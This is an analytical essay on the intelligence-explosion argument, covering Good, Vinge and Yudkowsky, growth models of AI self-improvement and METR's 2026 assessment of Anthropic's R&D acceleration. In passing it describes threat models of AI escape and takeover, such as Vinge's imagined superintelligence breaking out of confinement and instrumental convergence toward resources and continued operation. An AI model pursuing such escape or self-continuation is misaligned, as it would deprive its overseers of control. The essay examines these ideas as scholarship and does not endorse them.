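# The intelligence explosion as a threshold into unknown danger: the argument and its missing mechanism

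## The argument and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s, and it is now the starting point of a well-known argument for fearing advanced AI. Its proponents hold that once AI systems can improve themselves, progress will pass a point beyond which people can no longer predict what happens. They consider this a grave danger, though they don't claim to know how the harm would come about.

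An intelligence explosion would come from recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then does the same. AI research is intellectual work like any other. People think up changes to a model, write the code, run the experiments and read the results. A system that does these jobs well shortens the time it takes to build its successor. The successor does them better still, so the next system may arrive even sooner. How much sooner is disputed, but most people who use the term "intelligence explosion" mean a dramatic speedup. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) defines it as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

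If the loop ran far enough, it would produce superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, but they aren't considered superintelligent because they excel at only one task. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, defined superintelligence similarly, as a system vastly beyond human levels in virtually all areas.

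The word "singularity" is troublesome because writers on AI use it for several different things, some about speed and some about prediction. They borrowed the term from mathematics and physics. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function stops behaving regularly, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. An essay from the Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that both the laws of science and the ability to predict would fail there.

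### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a memoir of John von Neumann, a pioneer of the modern computer who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

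That sentence claims less than people have since read into it. It states that progress is accelerating but gives no rate or date. Strictly, it makes no claim about prediction, because a way of life can end even when what follows is foreseeable. It also doesn't mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata in his last years. His essay from that time, *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), likewise concerns technology in general and how technological changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships".

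Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" has a technical sense. A function has no limit at such a point, finite or infinite, and in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every value. If they meant the term technically, which Ulam doesn't indicate either way, they were picturing a curve that stops having a trend rather than one that shoots upwards.

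Alan Turing had by then made the connection to machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1951 statement in which he expected that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described the runaway process in 1959 and wrote the lasting version of the argument in 1965.

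In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. His argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, whereas current writers usually start with a system that is merely good at AI research and treat superintelligence as the result of repeated self-improvement.

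Good used the word "explosion" but gave no rate. He thought the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence was small. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reproduces a passage in which Good guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost". He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

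Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together would partly explain its behaviour. Other machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was admitting ignorance only of how the later machines would be engineered, and someone can have a fair idea of what a machine will do without knowing how it works. A collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth includes a stronger claim, that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

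Good nevertheless favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on building it early. The danger appears only in a proviso that people will need to invent nothing further so long as the machine is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it. Barrat complains that people almost always leave this proviso out when they quote the passage. In 1998 Good changed his mind. In a biographical note for a computing award, which nobody read out at the ceremony, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his first sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing the machines from taking over. The note contains no new theory of the explosion. Good changed only his view of where it would lead, so even for him, who thought of the idea, the explosion alone evidently did not settle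 whether humanity would survive.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word "singularity" to the idea. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* traces this use to a short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". The claim is almost entirely about prediction. He said nothing about speed beyond "soon", and he did not call the event dangerous. He complained, as a novelist, that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

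Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge set out the full version of the argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which combined claims about speed, prediction and danger. Most later discussion derives from that paper.

His speed claim is much stronger than Good's. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run through possibilities in their heads, and that superhuman minds would do this faster still. Those minds would also create even more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". The result would be an exponential runaway, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". When he asked what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, he added "or a day or two" in brackets. He said he would be surprised if the runaway began before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. AI was only one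 possible route. He thought computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

He described the limit on prediction as an "opaque wall across the future", with the unknowable behind it. He still guessed at what lay beyond, for instance that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, so he did not treat the wall as completely opaque.

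Vinge thought the era after the singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. He also distinguished his view from von Neumann's and Good's. He thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. In his view, Good had recognized the runaway growth in intelligence but had not considered its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

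In the slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described what comes after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", a much weaker claim than his earlier image of a wall. He was also more specific about the transition, distinguishing a soft takeoff, which would last years, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but called a hard one "a Very Bad Thing" because an event that abrupt is quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Both lead to superhuman minds, so he judged them differently because of their speed, without needing a further claim about unknowability.

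### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated them into three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He listed a core claim and a strong claim for each school.

He called the first school accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect the next few decades to bring only as much change as the last few will underestimate what is coming. In the strong version, the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. He named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

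The event horizon school is Vinge's, and Yudkowsky credits it with the original meaning of "singularity". Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, a single initial improvement leads to about ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies away. If the average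 is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. People speak of a threshold at one because a small difference in the strength of the feedback there determines whether progress dies away or keeps accelerating.

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools, because one denies that forecasts are possible beyond that point and the other expects progress to leave the old curve. Those two schools are also in tension, because saying that the intelligence explosion will end in superintelligence at the limits set by physics is a forecast about the period the first school calls unpredictable.

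The intelligence explosion and the unknowable future are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because predicting its moves would require playing at its level. But Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict because it was better at chess, and human engineers had made it better, without any feedback loop. Conversely, a system might improve itself very quickly towards a goal that everyone had correctly identified in advance. Observers would then lose track of how it worked but still know roughly what it would bring about. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore bears on whether an explosion will happen, but not on whether its outcome can be predicted.

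### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky also listed a "dreaded fourth meaning", that some unspecified enormous thing is going to happen and the people who believe in it are cranks. He ascribed it to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article, and was annoyed that they had come away with none of the three theses. He also complained that the many other definitions of the singularity he had heard usually lack separate premises and conclusions, which the argument combining the explosion with the unknowable future does have.

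- P1. AI that can do AI research would improve faster than people can follow.
- P2. The resulting systems would far exceed human ability.
- P3. People could not predict what such systems would do.
- P4. Systems that powerful and that unpredictable are a grave danger.
- Conclusion. People should treat the crossing point as a grave danger, although nobody can name a harm pathway.

The crossing point is the moment when AI systems become good enough at AI research to start the loop. P1 and P2 come from Good, with the speeds taken from Vinge. P3, the unknowability claim, is that people cannot predict what happens after an intelligence explosion, and it also comes from Vinge. P4 is the step that Good declined to take in 1965. He accepted the explosion and admitted that he could not guess how the later machines would work, but concluded that humanity should build an ultraintelligent machine soon.

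The premises depend on each other less than their numbering suggests. P2 does not follow from P1, since fast improvement might stop early. P3 and P4 do not need P1, because a superintelligence that arrived after a century of steady human effort would be just as powerful and perhaps just as hard to predict. Without P1, though, the argument would lose the crossing point and most of its urgency. P3 also differs considerably across Vinge's writings. The weak form, from 2005, is that the future becomes less predictable than it was. Hardly anyone would deny this, but for P4 to hold, a grave danger then has to follow from fairly ordinary ignorance. The strong form, absolute unpredictability, gives P4 more support but is much harder to defend.

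A harm pathway is a step-by-step causal account of how a system would come to cause a given harm. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid strike can supply one by identifying the asteroid, where and how hard it will hit, and whom the blast and fires will kill. A critic can check each step, and a government can look for the step that is easiest to interrupt. Someone who argues from P1 to P4 names a superintelligence and a grave danger but does not explain how the superintelligence would cause it. The mechanism gap is the absence of a specified harm pathway in an argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

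Vinge came close to supplying the missing mechanism in 1993. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and concluded that the prisoner would eventually find a way out. The story gives the prisoner a motive and an opportunity to escape, but Vinge named extinction as one possible outcome without saying what the prisoner would do once free. In a 1998 note, Good described the machines taking over, also without explaining how. This is a gap in the argument rather than a fact about the machines, so someone else might reach the same conclusion with every step explained.

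## Whether self-improving AI would cross a threshold

Defenders of P1 and P2, the premises about runaway improvement and superhuman ability, often speak of AI crossing a threshold, but they use the word for three different things. Some mean progress that keeps speeding itself up without outside help. Others mean a level of ability, usually the ability to do all of AI research without people. The third meaning is Vinge's opaque wall, a limit on prediction.

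AI could reach that level of ability without setting off self-feeding growth. Each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress would slow even with a vast automated workforce.

The level of ability matters because any work people still do limits the speed of the self-improvement loop. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work in AI research instantly, and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Research then goes ten times faster, but improving the AI won't speed it up further until people hand over some of that last tenth. The speed of research depends entirely on the quality of the AI only once people have handed over all of it.

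### The growth model

Economists have a standard way to describe how research effort turns into better technology, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a simple model of this type to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Software then improves at the rate

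dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ gives the effect of added research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given team improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if it is positive that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

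Now replace the people with AI and keep the hardware fixed. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, and if λ is smaller they get longer. The usual measure is the returns parameter r = λ/β, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

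If β is 1, the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1.2, then the second doubling takes about ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half months. If λ is 0.7 instead, the second takes nearly 15 months and the tenth six and a half years.

| λ (equal to r when β = 1) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | When the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 months | 56 months | month 64 |
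| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months | month 93 |
| 1.1 | 6.4 months | 90 months | month 179 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 0.7 | 78 months | about 30 years | never |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in every row, so r decides how soon that happens. (The speed also depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but the doublings shorten only as fast as in the row for 1.1.)

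The equation cannot hold all the way to infinity. With λ = 1.2, software quality would be doubling in less than a day about a week before month 93, although developers currently take weeks or months to train a new model. The software would by then be nearly nine trillion times better than at the start, and nobody has reason to think that a fixed stock of chips could yield so much improvement. At some point λ must fall or β must rise. At best, the equation describes the early part of the curve, and how long that part lasts depends on how far software is from its physical limits.

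Mathematicians call such an infinity a singularity, but it isn't necessarily Vinge's wall, because a curve can be steep and still predictable. Anyone who knew λ and β could calculate years ahead how good the software would be in any month before the 93rd, though not how a more intelligent agent would act. In practice nobody knows λ and β that precisely, and small differences matter. In the table, raising λ from 1.1 to 1.3 brings the infinity forward by almost ten years. This is an ordinary measurement problem that better data would reduce.

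### From better researchers to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He defined AI+ as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that human-level AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision by people to stop.

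The important step is the last one, which follows Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. It depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the gains can level off. If the first generation improves on its designers by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

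Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much slower than Vinge's day or two. Even on the decelerating curve with λ = 0.7, software becomes a thousand times better in about 30 years. So if software quality is even a rough measure of intelligence, Chalmers's conclusion could be true with r well below 1. He gives much more support to P2 than to P1.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), also a philosopher, disputes the growth premises. For self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average human, its intelligence would have to grow very fast for a long time. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and some parts, such as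 building chips, involve physical work. Growth also runs into resource limits. Finally, a large improvement in technology may bring only a small gain in intelligence. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad is right that defenders of P1 have to argue for sustained growth rather than assume it. But his evidence that ideas get harder to find only shows that β is positive, which everybody who uses the growth model grants. The usual illustration is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period, so r is nearly 5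 on those figures. Chip researchers also had ever better equipment, so their effort alone doesn't explain all of this, and chips aren't AI software. Still, r was apparently far above 1 in the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find.

The point about chess is weak because chess ratings are already logarithmic. A gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten at any starting rating, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Bottlenecks are a better objection because the growth model with a fixed λ leaves them out. If experiments or chip deliveries limit the pace of research, each added researcher contributes less than the one before, and λ falls as the automated workforce grows.

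If experiments or chip deliveries limit the pace of research, each added researcher contributes less than the one before, and λ falls as the automated workforce grows.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Sebastian Benthall, 2017), a reply to Bostrom, argued for a different kind of limit, which is that an agent cannot make up for missing data by modifying itself. Benthall modelled an intelligent agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with odds on each hypothesis and adjusts them as data come in. Such an agent can rewrite itself to calculate faster or more accurately, but it still has only the evidence it has collected. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and ten tosses give six heads. The evidence favours the biased coin by about 1.2 to 1, and a superintelligence with only those ten tosses can do no better. With 600 heads in a thousand tosses, the evidence favours the biased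 coin by over 500 million to one, and anyone with a calculator can work that out. Benthall concluded that policy should focus on who has access to data.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that current AI is anywhere near the ceiling it sets. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic about the explosion, writes that the most powerful models still need far more training data than humans do. If so, better software could learn much more from the data it already has. Machines can also produce their own data in fields where they can check the answers. A chess program plays itself millions of times, and a system that writes mathematical proofs can test each one.

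An AI system can also collect new evidence, but it must then wait for the results. The wait may be short in AI research, because most experiments run on computers, but it may be years in medicine or politics. Benthall's limit therefore barely affects P1, but it is a real problem for P2, which also covers those slower fields. Naam expects superhuman performance in games, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where checking is easy, but doubts that this will automatically bring superhuman judgement elsewhere.

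### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could replace every remote worker at a leading AI company while hardware stayed the same. To estimate r, they compare the growth rates of software and research effort. When both grow steadily, r is the number of times software doubles while effort doubles once. One of their sources, an OpenAI study of image recognition, found that the computing power needed to run a system at a given standard fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They find that software in several areas of computer science has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, so r is probably above 1. They conclude that AI could become dramatically more capable within months on fixed hardware.

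Counting only researchers leaves out the computing power they used. Imagine that software quality doubles every 12 months, the number of researchers every 18 months, and the computing power for experiments every 6. If only the researchers matter, r is 18/12, or 1.5. If researchers and computing power matter equally, total research input doubles every 9 months and r is 0.75. If hardware is then fixed, only the researchers multiply, which halves the strength of the loop to about 0.38 and makes an explosion harder still. These figures are invented, but they show that the same record of progress can imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much computing power contributed to it.

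Eth and Davidson see the fixed supply of computing power and the months needed to train each new system as major obstacles. They answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so automated researchers could keep speeding them up. They add that in reality companies would keep buying hardware, which makes an explosion more likely than their calculation suggests.

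Naam reaches nearly the opposite result. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength on the same scale as r, with 1 as the break-even point, the loop is now at only 0.1 to 0.2. His evidence includes OpenAI's records of its models' performance on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. At a success rate of 80%, they could handle tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On coding benchmarks, a leading model had handled tasks of about three hours at the same success rate. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

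Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, according to Noah Smith's summary on his economics blog Noahpinion. They estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As with computer chips, the rising price shows that β is above zero, but this is decisive evidence against an explosion only if β exceeds λ.

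The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, thinks automation will overwhelm these diminishing returns. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has improved quickly because developers can check its answers and train on them. In about three years, it went from failing at four-digit addition to reportedly solving a famous open problem. He adds that an AI researcher would work day and night at ten times human speed, and so do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. But this is an estimate of the increase in E, and progress depends on E^λ. If λ were 0.5, 50 times the effort would make progress about seven times as fast, or less if experiments had to wait for computers.

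### What has happened inside the companies

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers examined unpublished data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff between August and October 2026. They wanted to determine how fast the company's models were improving, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it.

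One measure of progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's safety rules also use a twofold acceleration as a test.

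METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% is a share of the added speed, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI is making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

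Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time on code, producing eight times as much would make them about 2.8 times as productive overall, or between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI mostly speeds up the less important code. The estimates get smaller as the measure gets closer to the progress of the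 models themselves, which is what P1 is about.

The benchmark evidence also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. One is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Another is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

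Even so, the report weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Naam had written in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Mowshowitz thinks this can still be argued from publicly released models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Naam's data on research tasks are easier to reconcile with METR's findings. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that needs help every 15 minutes may still double the pace of the people using it.

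A doubling of the pace does not show that progress is self-sustaining. Researchers who get a better tool speed up once, and they keep speeding up only if the tool keeps improving quickly enough. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper in METR's *Notes* that models both how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. METR's figures from Anthropic bear on the first question. To learn about r, one would need to know how much of the speed would remain if the company stopped adding computers and staff. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its current view. Two years of progress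 in one year is also well short of GovAI's definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires years of progress in months.

Researchers in the field disagree along similar lines. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to doing the development itself, but their predictions diverged after that point. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see more of the evidence but also have a stake in the technology. Twenty-five interviews can't show which of these explains the difference. Many of those interviewed took the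 danger seriously without agreeing on r.

### Whether the explosion is the line that matters

In November 2026 Smith argued that this debate may matter less than it appears to. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present pace, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Steady progress would then make P2 true even if P1 were false, and P3 and P4 don't depend on P1 either.

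Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would have smooth effects. He observes that most technologies, such as electrification, make little difference until they are useful enough to adopt, and then change an industry quickly. On this view, society would cross many thresholds, one for each job that AI becomes good enough to do, and none would require AI to improve itself.

This is a good reason not to treat r = 1 as the boundary between safety and danger. But companies have kept up the present pace by spending more and more on computers and staff, and Garicano and Imas find that each step costs more than the last. If the money or the chips ran short while r was below 1, progress would slow down and the last few doublings could take decades, whereas if r were above 1, better software would make up for the missing resources. Smith's argument therefore needs the spending to continue long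 enough for AI to become superhuman. It may well continue, but predicting that means forecasting investment as much as AI progress.

Faster progress also gives people less time to react. In the example with λ = 1.2, the last three of the ten doublings take about a year in total, instead of the three years they would take at a constant pace. Eth and Davidson worry that the next generation of AI would make existing safeguards inadequate before anyone had replaced them. They add that rules based on counting computer chips would miss an explosion driven by software alone.

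Smith's own case against slowing AI down depends on the same difference. He argues that halving the pace would only postpone an explosion from, say, 2032 to 2037, and that safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. He allows that slowing down might give that research time to catch up if progress were steady. He therefore seems to accept that an explosion would be harder to survive than steady progress towards the same abilities, though he does not find it obvious that it would be more dangerous.

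## What can and cannot be predicted about a more intelligent agent

Vinge came to P3, the unknowability claim, through writing fiction. He had tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what a far cleverer character would do, a novelist would have to be that clever too. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed, opens with Vinge's account of the episode.

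The same reasoning applies to real agents. You cannot always predict what a more intelligent agent will do next. If you could, you would be able to do the same thing in its place and get equally good results, so the agent would not be more capable than you.

That argument is sound, but it shows only that your predictions must sometimes be wrong. An amateur might correctly guess 90% of a chess engine's moves, because many, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious. If her guesses are independent, her chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is about 1.5%. On average she would miss four, and four bad moves are easily enough to lose, so she can predict the engine well and still be a much weaker player.

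This argument is about the agent's choices and does not prove Vinge's broader claim about the future as a whole. His opaque wall would follow only if people had to know each choice to know where the choices lead.

### Actions, means, goals and outcomes

A forecaster may be able to predict some things about an agent, such as its next action, the means it will use, its goal or the final outcome, but not others. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident before he gets in that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route.

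To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. One reader of the post replied that there was nothing strange about it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows what the temperature will be but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. The driver and the thermostat both reach the same result through different actions, depending on the circumstances.

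Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being unsure what a more capable agent will do and being confident that it will reach its goal. The term is named after Vinge, but the idea contradicts the strong form of his claim. Arbital's entry explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

Chess ratings put numbers on it. In the Elo system, if one player's rating is Δ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

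E = 1/(1+10^(−Δ/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a lead of 800 it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. (A score of 0.91 is not quite a 91% chance of winning, since 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games would also produce it.) The formula uses nothing but the two ratings. The weaker player cannot name the moves that will beat him, yet he knows his likely score before the game starts, and the wider the gap, the surer he can be.

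Yudkowsky says he plays chess too poorly to tell a world champion from an ordinary grandmaster. To guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Garry Kasparov is the better player changes only who he expects to win, not which moves he expects.

Arbital takes this further with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you would expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake and your prospects improve. So if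 you know that an agent is competent, you can infer something about the outcome that you could not infer from the probabilities of its next move.

People may also be able to predict an agent's means without knowing its goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine, they could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, whatever the electricity was for. Instrumental convergence extends this idea to behaviour. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

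### Away from the chessboard

The outcome is unusually easy to predict in chess because everyone knows the goal, the rules don't change, both players see the whole board, and no move depends on chance.

Knowing the agent's goal matters most for predicting the outcome. In losing chess, a variant of chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Suppose an observer knows that a program is rated 800 points above its opponent but not whether they are playing chess or losing chess. She can be confident that the program will win, but she cannot say whether it will finish with most of its pieces or with none. Under Vingean uncertainty, she can forecast the outcome only conditional on the program's goal, which she has to learn some other way.

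*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how well an observer can use an AI system's past behaviour to predict what it will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act. Many different internal models of the world may fit that behaviour, and the observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative would be better for the system under all of them. The paper calls a system weakly predictable in a given situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. So she might be unable to name a superintelligence's next action and still know some things it won't do, which would be very useful if those included the dangerous actions.

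A game with fixed rules has a complete list of possible actions. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a spectator who knows nothing about chess can give each one a probability of 5%, and about 5% of the moves he rates this way will occur. Nobody has such a list for the real world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the same contrast and argues that general AI systems are more fundamentally unpredictable because they have to learn many different tasks in training.

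Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner as an example of an action that forecasters would leave off their list of what an agent might do. People in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house by running cold river water over a surface. Shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not have recognised it as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. Without a complete list, forecasters can't spread their probabilities over everything an agent might do. They can still forecast the outcome if they know the agent's goal, because having options they never thought of makes the agent more likely to reach it.

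A system can also be unpredictable without being superior. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might search options that people find hard to think about and still be less competent overall than they are. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour can be viewed this way. People would have no reason to expect such a system to succeed, so surprise alone is poor evidence of superintelligence.

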